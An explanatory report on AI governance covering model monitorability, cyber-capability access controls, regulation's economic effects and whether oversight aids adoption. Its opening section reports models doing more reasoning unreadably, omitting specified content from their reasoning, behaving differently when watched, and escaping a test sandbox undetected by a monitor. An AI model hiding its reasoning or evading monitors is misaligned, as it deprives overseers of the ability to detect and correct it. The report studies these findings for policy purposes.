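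In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its forthcoming Astra model with a technique that also made less of the model's thinking visible. The technique, recurrent depth, lets a model pass an intermediate result through the same internal layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read.

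Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable, according to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. His position was awkward because he had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to protect and report monitorability, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI had, however, published its tests for others to use and added results for several earlier models to its safety documents.

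The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

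The clearest change is in how much a model can work out without writing. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about six. A monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning could therefore miss a good deal of its thinking, though the test doesn't show how often Astra leaves out anything that matters in ordinary use.

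It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recurrent depth, because Astra is a stronger model in other ways. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a version of Astra without recurrent depth on the same computing budget and compare the two models' performance. The difference would be the monitorability tax, the performance that OpenAI chose not to give up to keep Astra's reasoning readable.

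AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. OpenAI's earlier paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described models' difficulty in doing this as reassuring. Models still struggle to keep leaving the content out over tens of thousands of words.

In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught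 almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The refusals illustrate Mills's (2026) point in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. A developer might accept less monitoring of a model that rarely misbehaves, but the developer relies partly on monitoring to be confident that it rarely does. AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is watching.

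### Cyber capability

Computer security is a hard case for restriction because attackers and defenders need the same help. A request to find the flaws in a program reads much the same whether it comes from the program's author or from a thief. A filter that blocked all such requests would also stop the people who repair the flaws. By contrast, few people have a legitimate need for instructions to make a nerve agent, so a filter can block them with little effect on anyone else.

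Companies have therefore tried to judge the user as well as the request. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals verify their identity, and companies apply on behalf of their staff, to get fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic took a narrower approach in April with Project Glasswing. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws first.

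Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer gives early access to the people responsible for fixing 600 of them, and they fix 500 before the public release. Attackers who then get the model can find only the remaining 500. But the people responsible for fixing the other 400 don't have the model until the release. If attackers obtain an equally capable one elsewhere before then, those people are worse off than if the model had been released openly from the start.

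The availability of other models also affects how many people tolerate restrictions. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that leading developers are under pressure to stop customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A security researcher whose requests keep failing can switch to one of these models, as can an attacker. When the researcher switches, the developer loses a customer and can no longer see what the researcher is doing.

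Security researchers' main complaint is that safeguards get in the way of ordinary defensive work. When OpenAI launched its programme, it acknowledged that restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith. Verification helps those who can pass it, but it suits an employee of a large security firm better than a volunteer who maintains a software library or a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym. This problem wouldn't show up in the number of approved users, which leaves out everyone who was turned down, gave up or never applied.

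Anthropic has also studied building the restriction into the model. Its *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to confine knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules, which the company can switch on or off. In principle, one model could then serve the public with a module off and verified defenders with it on. This would probably work better for facts about pathogens than for hacking, since programmers use much the same skill to find a security flaw as to find any other bug. Switching that skill off could make the model worse at writing and repairing software.

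## Does regulation slow the development and use of AI?

Regulation slows some AI work, but nobody has shown that it slows AI as a whole by much. The evidence of losses is strongest for small firms, new products and start-ups that rely on foreign investors. The EU's main AI law doesn't yet provide enough evidence to answer the question, because its most demanding duties don't begin until December 2027. The longest record of evidence is on the data-protection law that the EU introduced in 2018, and researchers still disagree about how much damage it did.

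### How a rule can slow a company

A law might require a start-up that sells an AI tool for ranking job applicants to test the tool, document it and have it assessed before sale. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* reports a survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups, taken before the EU finished the law, on the cost of such requirements. About half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and 19% expected to pay more.

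Much of that work is the same for firms of any size. A bill of €330,000 is 16.5% of yearly revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million, but less than 0.02% for one that takes in €2 billion. Some small firms may therefore leave the market and lose their customers to larger rivals. In the same survey, 16% of the start-ups said they would consider giving up AI development.

Delay can cost as much as compliance. If the tool would earn €50,000 a month, waiting six months for an assessment would cost the start-up €300,000, or more if a rival signs up its customers in the meantime.

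Unclear rules can stop a project that clear rules would allow. Suppose a tool would cost a start-up €1 million to build and would bring in €1.6 million if regulators accept it, but nothing if they don't. At even odds, the expected income is €800,000, less than the cost, so the start-up doesn't build it. If regulators announced their decision first, the start-up would build the tool whenever they accepted it, and make a profit of €600,000.

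Common rules can instead lower compliance costs for firms that sell in many countries. If each of the EU's 27 countries had its own AI law and each cost €50,000 to satisfy, a firm selling in all of them would pay €1.35 million. A single law costing €330,000 would save that firm about €1 million. But a firm that sells in only one country would pay €280,000 more, so even a common rule can favour large firms.

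US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). They also point out that "AI legislation" covers matters as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI. Most companies therefore probably have to deal with only a fraction of those laws.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Programmers in nearby countries kept access, which gave economists a comparison group.

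*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares how the work of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France changed after Italy banned ChatGPT. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a software release on a typical day. In the first two working days of the ban, that share fell in Italy by 1.2 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to Austria and France. Over the next three working days, there was no significant difference.

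The 50% fall in output that the paper describes is a fall in releases, which are only one kind of output. Total activity did not fall, and two broader measures of output showed no significant change. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure. The 50% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 90%.

A year later, the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days after the ban with the same four days a week earlier. This time, the ban had no significant effect on whether a user did productive work on a given day. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, so a large overall drop is unlikely. However,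 Italian users closed about a third fewer reported problems.

Less experienced users, defined as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these users' proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Another possibility is that ChatGPT had distracted them.

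Neither paper provides much evidence about the effects of a ban today. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a rival coding tool, and searches for software that gets around such blocks jumped after the ban. ChatGPT also did much less of programmers' work in 2023 than coding agents do now, so a sudden ban today would probably be far more disruptive.

The ban also affected finance. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, they found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for Italian shares widened, a sign that investors were less sure what the shares were worth. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Capital Market Consequences of Generative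 AI*, adds that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. Losing a chatbot for a month is very unlikely to have reduced a firm's value that much, so investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for much longer.

### What European firms report

ACT, an industry association for small technology firms, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 such firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. It campaigns against strict AI rules, and *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes it as a trade group.

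| | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that actively use AI | 50% | 62% |
| AI users that have fully integrated it into their work | 32% | 45% |
| Developers that report launch delays due to regulation | 58% | 44% |
| Median cost saving from AI | 8.9% | 10.7% |

Six in ten European firms also reported delayed access to the most advanced models, and more than a third of developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules.

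In a later article, ACT called regulation the likely main cause of the gap in AI use. The survey can't establish that, because European and American firms also differ in size, funding and customers. American developers also blamed regulation for delays (44%), though most of those who did called the delays moderate. If people tend to blame rules for delays that have several causes, the 14-point difference is a better guide to the effect of European law than the 58%.

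ACT estimates that delays cost the average European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of this is savings that firms missed while they waited for AI models. To calculate the missed savings, ACT takes a typical firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million and adjusts them for the length of the delay, the share of firms affected and similar factors. But it leaves out the share of expenses that AI saves, which was 8.9% in its own survey, so it effectively assumes that AI would have eliminated the affected expenses entirely. Including the 8.9% reduces the missed savings from $78,000–$313,000 to about $7,000–$28,000, and the total to about $38,000–$90,000. The rest of the total depends on ACT's assumption that firms that lost clients also lost 5% to 10% of their revenue.

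The survey also provides little evidence about the AI Act in particular. It dates from September 2025, according to ACT's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), before the duties for high-risk systems applied to anyone. ACT blames several laws together, including the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology platforms treat rivals and customers. One of its members complained that Apple's AI features arrived late in Europe. Apple cited uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act when it announced a delay to three such features in 2024, according to the German broadcaster DW.

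Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds* describes another industry survey, commissioned by Amazon's cloud computing business. Of the companies surveyed, 68% found the EU AI Act difficult to interpret. Those unsure of their duties expected to invest nearly 30% less in AI over the following year. But companies with little interest in AI have less reason to study the law or invest, so clearer rules might not close the whole gap.

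### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act bans some uses and requires companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them, an approach borrowed from EU product safety law. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used in listed areas such as education and the courts. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and a voluntary code of practice explains how their developers can comply.

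In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) gives the case for the delay, which is that firms would have a clearer path to compliance and more time to follow new guidelines and adapt their systems to technical requirements.

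The Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Without the delay, many firms would have had to certify their systems before those standards were published. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* warns that when a company does this, its own paperwork tends to define what the law requires in practice. A cautious company might then spend far more than necessary, while a careless one could set its requirements too low.

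Postponement also has drawbacks. People affected by high-risk systems wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared early have spent money that their rivals could put off spending. It may also replace one uncertainty with another, since a firm that has seen one deadline move may expect the next to move too. Funcas adds that a delay would weaken the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules. European firms benefit from that effect because their foreign rivals then bear similar costs.

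Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for signs that the Act slowed innovation before its duties began. They studied AI-enabled healthcare devices over six years and found no significant change in the number approved in the EU after the Act was announced. This is some evidence that the prospect of regulation doesn't scare companies away, at least in healthcare. But medical device companies already work under strict rules, so one more law may worry them less than it would worry a software start-up.

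Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared patent applications before and after three major EU policies. Applications for core AI technology grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States. However, the "after" period for the AI Act was only 2021, when the EU had proposed the law but not yet passed it. The EU was also subsidising chips and AI research at about that time. The result shows that European inventors kept applying for patents after the law was proposed, but not what they will do once they have to comply with it.

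### What happened after the 2018 data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights to see, correct and erase the data companies hold about them, and restricts how companies may use it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. About a third of available apps left the store around that time, but they had only about 3.3% of the market, so most users would hardly have noticed.

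The 47% fall in new apps entering the store after the law could matter more. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts also produced fewer successes, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the lower rate of entry would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third. This estimate excludes any value consumers place on better privacy.

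In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and in 2018 it carried out its first mass removal of outdated ones. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and the number of apps in its store did not fall similarly.

The objection that a purge by Google caused the exits is a strong one, because Janßen and colleagues had no group of apps that the GDPR left untouched. About 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the law, but so did 38% to 50% of those from developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. They take this as a sign that the law had worldwide effects, but a purge would produce the same pattern. Their survey of 650 German app developers is more direct evidence that the law caused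 at least some exits. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The reply explains the drop in new apps less well. By late 2018 the number of new apps entering Apple's store had also fallen by half, which a purge by Google can't explain. Entry began to fall before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or something else may have affected both stores.

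The loss in investment was smaller and more temporary. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of almost 98,000 venture capital deals. After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers put the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. Start-ups that relied on data or had never raised money before were affected most. Some of the researchers had outside support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

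The study found no significant decline in EU deals by European investors, even though the same law applied. American investors began to join deals alongside European partners, who knew the local rules, and the American retreat eased over time. This suggests that American investors pulled back in large part because they were unfamiliar with the law. If compliance costs alone had made the start-ups less valuable, European investors should have pulled back too.

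Most research has found some harm to companies. Yun (2024) quotes the economist Garrett Johnson, whose review concluded that studies had "largely—though not universally" documented it. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from the French data protection regulator, argues, however, that many studies cover online advertising, which depends on personal data far more than most industries do. It cites a broader study that found a 2.1% fall in EU technology firms' profits but no fall in their sales. CNIL enforces the law and so has an interest in a favourable verdict, but it accepts that large firms cope with compliance more easily than small ones.

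CNIL also argues that critics can't complain about both high compliance costs and weak enforcement in the same country. But both can be true if careful firms pay to comply while careless ones ignore the law and rarely get caught. Weak enforcement would then make the law more damaging to the firms that obey it.

Nearly all of these studies measure companies' losses, and very few also measure the benefits to people. CNIL cites one estimate that UK consumers would value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year. A law can reduce the number of apps and still leave people better off, but nobody has totalled the GDPR's gains and losses.

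### Can a rule pay for itself?

In the 1990s the business economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules could help the companies they restrict. Economists call the claim that regulation prompts innovation the weak version of this Porter hypothesis. The strong version adds that companies gain more from that innovation than they lose by complying. If a rule costs a firm €200,000 and leads it to invent a process that saves €50,000, the case supports only the weak version.

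Tomić and Dragičević, citing reviews and studies of environmental regulation, report that the weak version has some support and the strong version remains contested. Carbon pricing, for example, has shifted patents from combustion engines towards clean technology. Critics of the strong version usually object that a profit-seeking company should not need a law to make it find savings. The strong version can still hold where managers have overlooked a saving, or where a new process pays off only if rivals have to adopt it too.

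The GDPR fits the weak version better than the strong one. CNIL points to the growth of companies that sell privacy technology. Tomić and Dragičević found that patent applications in computer security and encryption grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States after the law. But when they counted only patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a common sign of higher quality, the growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. These figures cover technologies that the GDPR made more valuable, not the apps and advertising tools that companies abandoned. The 2.1% fall in profits suggests that, for the average technology firm, the gains did not cover the costs.

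The strong version is less likely to hold for AI than for pollution. Regulators can price carbon by the tonne and let each company find the cheapest way to emit less. AI harms have no common unit, so lawmakers tend to require procedures and documents, which give companies less reason to innovate. AI also changes faster than the law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear limits and fairly stable risks once it is on sale, whereas an agent can take up new tools and tasks afterwards. A company could therefore pay for an assessment that later becomes out of date.

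The comparison holds better when a rule requires a measurable result, such as an error rate below 1% on a realistic test. Companies would then compete to build cheaper and more accurate checks. A rule could pay for itself if it led companies to a method that was as profitable as the freight company's AI screening and that they would not have found otherwise.

### Duties for large developers only

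American states have taken a narrower approach than the EU. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe three laws aimed at companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
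| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If complying cost such a company $5 million a year, 15 times the upper figure in the European start-up survey, that would be less than 1% of its revenue. The main duties are to publish, report and undergo audits, so a developer doesn't have to wait for a regulator to approve each model. Start-ups below the threshold have no direct compliance costs. These laws avoid most of the delay and nearly all of the burden on small firms.

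Their differences create little extra work because a company can adopt the strictest version of each duty. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, if the two states define incidents similarly. This approach is harder with product rules, where one state may require a test that another state's test doesn't cover.

But narrow laws also do less. A small company can build a biased hiring tool on a large developer's model, and a safety framework for the model will not reveal how employers use the tool. Product rules can cover that company, but it may struggle to afford compliance. New York's penalties are also modest. A first fine is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer covered, so a developer that didn't fear bad publicity might find it cheaper to break the law than to spend $5 million obeying it.

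### Measuring harms before restricting AI

To judge any of these laws, regulators need to know how much harm AI does with and without them. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Wharton School, 2026), Esmer and Ozel argue for a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification.

Santoro (2026) warns in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a basic measurement problem threatens the new reporting rules in the EU and several US states. Without figures for use, incident counts can mislead about a rule's effect. If reported incidents fall from 100 to 80 after a rule takes effect but people use AI half as much, the rate of harm has risen 60%, and the rule may have discouraged use without making AI safer. Measuring a rule's effect would therefore require companies to report usage as well as incidents.

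ACT also argues against regulating before anyone knows the outcome. It prefers regulatory sandboxes, where companies try products under a regulator's supervision before lawmakers write permanent rules. This approach makes sense for harms that are common, visible and reversible, such as a chatbot misquoting a shop's returns policy. Regulators can count complaints for a year and then decide whether a rule is worthwhile. The approach makes much less sense for attacks on a power grid, because the first one could do more damage than years of compliance would cost.

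Measuring the harm AI causes requires some regulation, since companies have little reason to publish their own failures if their rivals don't. A duty to report failures costs much less than an assessment before sale, and it would give lawmakers some of the evidence they need to decide which systems require an assessment. The EU could collect figures on high-risk systems before December 2027, while the AI Act's duties for those systems are still on hold. Without these figures, researchers will have no baseline for judging whether the duties reduced harm, and they may end up knowing far more about the Act's costs than its benefits, as happened with the GDPR.

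## Does oversight make people and organisations readier to use AI?

In experiments, people are readier to use an AI if they can adjust its output, but certificates and labels have much less effect. Companies with more AI oversight report better returns, but nobody has shown that the oversight caused them. Many companies have adopted AI without first developing the oversight to match.

### What the trust argument requires

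Wilson argues that testing builds trust and so increases use. Suppose a hospital trusts an AI to write appointment letters but not to read scans. An independent laboratory then tests and certifies the AI. The hospital's managers now expect fewer missed tumours, so they let it read scans, and doctors have more time for patients.

This works only if the managers held back because they feared errors, not because of the price or their staff's worries about their jobs. The gains from the extra use also have to exceed the expense of testing and the harm from the remaining errors. And the managers need to be able to tell whether a label is backed by a demanding test.

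Suppose the AI saves the hospital $60 a scan and a missed finding costs it $2,000. Half the systems on the market miss something in 1% of scans, and the other half in 9%. The hospital can't tell them apart, so it expects errors to cost $100 a scan and buys none of them. If a test passes all the good systems and none of the bad ones, errors in a certified system cost $20 a scan, and the hospital gains $40 a scan by using it.

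If the test also passes half the bad systems, a third of certified systems are bad, and errors cost about $73 a scan on average. A hospital that knows this still buys nothing, but one that trusts the certificate uses more AI and loses about $13 a scan. The certificate is worth following only if the test rejects more than two-thirds of the bad systems.

Buyers may struggle to judge this. EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted a central body to issue AI labels, so that companies couldn't make up their own.

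### Certificates, trust and control in experiments

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank with an automated adviser. Some learned nothing about the adviser's quality. Others learned that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. These assurances had almost no effect on trust or on the amount people invested, but trust changed substantially when people learned that an investment had succeeded or failed.

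The money was imaginary, and people may care more about certificates when their own savings are at stake. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such advisers called certification very important, and research in which seals increased trust in online shops. One explanation they discuss is that a label helps only when people start out with little trust.

Warnings have a similarly weak effect on behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with 2,610 participants, using an AI that flattered its users. The stronger warnings lowered trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but hardly changed how much the AI's advice influenced people.

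*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegate more to an AI when they think it is accurate, but that participants changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. If good results justified raising an estimate of the AI's accuracy from 70% to 90%, a typical participant would raise it to about 80%. A supplier that improves its oversight may therefore wait a long time for customers to respond.

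People who trust an AI often still want to check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computer science students, assessed an AI's answers to questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times higher. But at the highest trust rating, participants still chose to check in 37 of 64 cases.

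They also became more willing to delegate with each task, even when their trust stayed the same, so familiarity may account for some of what people attribute to trust. Those who could inspect and edit a diagram of the AI's interpretation of events were also more willing to delegate, although the groups were small. All these choices were intentions; nobody handed over a task.

Control has a clearer effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) paid people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and let them choose whether to rely on a model. When people had to accept its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Explaining how the model worked raised the share who chose it only from 60.2% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

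The option to adjust also reduced the average error from 128 bicycles to about 110, mostly because more people used the model. They would have done better still by accepting its predictions unchanged, since its average error was about 80.

More use doesn't always mean better decisions, however. In *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But the decisions became less accurate, and participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst.

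Managers, who decide whether a company adopts AI, may react to oversight differently from users. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) showed more than 1,000 American managers randomly chosen information about proposed AI regulations. Larsen's summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that managers attached more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination but became less inclined to adopt AI. They may have expected high compliance costs, or the information may have reminded them of dangers they had overlooked. The prospect of regulation did not reassure them, although a product that had already passed a test might have.

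Some reluctance to use AI comes from the worry that it will replace workers, which a safety certificate would not remove. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, an experiment with 2,000 British and American managers, information about AI replacing workers reduced the managers' intention to adopt it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

### Do companies with more oversight earn more from AI?

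Several consultancies that sell AI governance services have published surveys linking governance to better results. In EY's survey of executives at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, those whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. PwC (2025) reports that nearly 60% of executives think responsible AI raises returns and efficiency. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* describes a KPMG survey of more than 1,750 senior leaders, in which companies that built governance into their everyday decisions reported stronger performance.

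These results could arise even if oversight had no effect. Suppose AI succeeds at 50 of 100 companies before any of them buys a monitoring system. Those 50 have more money to spend, so 60% of them buy one, compared with 40% of the others. AI has then succeeded at 30 of the 50 companies with monitoring and 20 of the 50 without it, so companies with monitoring are 50% more likely to have succeeded with AI.

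Wider use of AI could also explain both growth and confidence in governance, because a company that uses AI more has more opportunities to profit from it and more reason to oversee it. In a survey of 950 people by Grant Thornton (2026), both rose as companies integrated AI further into their work. *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* (Kelly, 2026) reports that rising adoption led British companies to invest more in governance, whereas the trust argument predicts that governance increases adoption.

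The surveys also rely on executives' judgements of their own company's governance and success, and they mostly cover large companies. Hirsch, who worked on a similar survey at Ohio State University, warned that a broader sample would give a less optimistic picture.

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, counted references to responsible AI in 2,452 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies between 2011 and 2021. Companies whose executives talked more about responsible AI obtained more patents the following year, even after the researchers accounted for how much the executives talked about AI in general. The link was strong when executives talked about explaining AI's decisions or protecting people's authority to decide. Companies whose executives talked more about fairness obtained fewer patents, though that result was weaker.

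The order of events makes it less likely that the patents prompted the talk about responsible AI. But Xiong and colleagues mainly compared companies within the same industry, rather than each company with its own past, so inventive companies may simply talk more about responsible AI. The study also measured talk and patents, which are not the same as oversight and productive use. The raw correlation was only 0.16, so differences in talk account for less than 3% of the variation in patents.

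A better study would measure the same companies before and after they introduced oversight. *Corporate AI Safety Governance and Firm Productivity* (Chen, 2026) describes data that might allow this, with 18,637 yearly records from 4,421 listed Chinese companies.

### Waymo and Cruise

A driverless car company can lose permission to operate within weeks of an accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then halted driverless operations across the country, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.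 General Motors stopped funding the service that December, citing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept growing and now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

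Waymo has had failures too. On 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, so the restriction harmed Waymo much less than the earlier suspension had harmed Cruise.

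The two cases show that a company can grow quickly under close regulation, and that misleading a regulator can greatly increase a company's losses from one crash. They can't show that better oversight caused Waymo's success. Waymo started earlier, its wealthy parent company kept funding it, and its technology may have been better for reasons unrelated to oversight. Passengers may also choose it for its price or convenience. To separate these causes, researchers would need data on many companies, or on cities that changed their rules at different times.

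The comparison is also more about permission than trust. A driverless taxi company needs a permit even if passengers are willing to ride, whereas most businesses can start using an AI agent without a regulator's approval.

### Minimum viable governance

A company can also lose potential users by making approval too slow. Burnham's *Balance AI innovation and risk with 'minimum viable governance'* describes an approach from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two other universities. Under this approach, a company uses the least governance that manages risk effectively while leaving it free to pursue opportunities. Governance above a "ceiling" creates approval bottlenecks that staff work around, while governance below a "floor" leads the company to break rules or lose track of who is accountable for a decision.

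The approach treats moving too slowly as a risk. Suppose a tool would save a company $10,000 a week but has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million failure. A 12-week review that cuts this chance to 4% reduces the expected loss by $60,000 but costs $120,000 in lost savings. A three-week review that cuts it to 5% is slightly less thorough but worthwhile, because it reduces the expected loss by $50,000 and costs only $30,000 in lost savings.

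The researchers recommend building controls into the tools to avoid delays. A company's AI platform can automatically hide sensitive data, block forbidden requests and keep an audit trail, so people review unusual cases instead of approving each use in advance.

*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank that used AI to flag possible fraud. The model's predictions were sound, but alerts went to the wrong team or to several at once, and some stayed open because nobody was responsible for them. The bank gave fraud analysts clearer authority to close weak alerts and set rules for passing on serious ones, which reduced delays. It was able to improve both oversight and speed because its old process was badly organised. Lanzolla and colleagues don't report how much time or money the changes saved.

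Minimum viable governance also has little measurement behind it. Burnham reports that organisations good at a related practice, which replaces detailed policies with a few principles, halved the time they took to make complex decisions. But well-run organisations may be better both at this practice and at making decisions quickly. A company can't work out from the definition how much governance it needs at minimum, and one that has had no serious failure may have enough governance or may have been lucky.

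### How insurance and standards could speed adoption

Insurance can make a company readier to use AI by replacing a small chance of bankruptcy with a known cost. Suppose an AI tool is worth $20,000 a year to a clinic but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. The average loss is $5,000 a year, but the clinic may refuse the tool because one claim would bankrupt it. If an insurer covers the claim for $8,000 a year, the clinic can adopt the tool and gain $12,000 a year.

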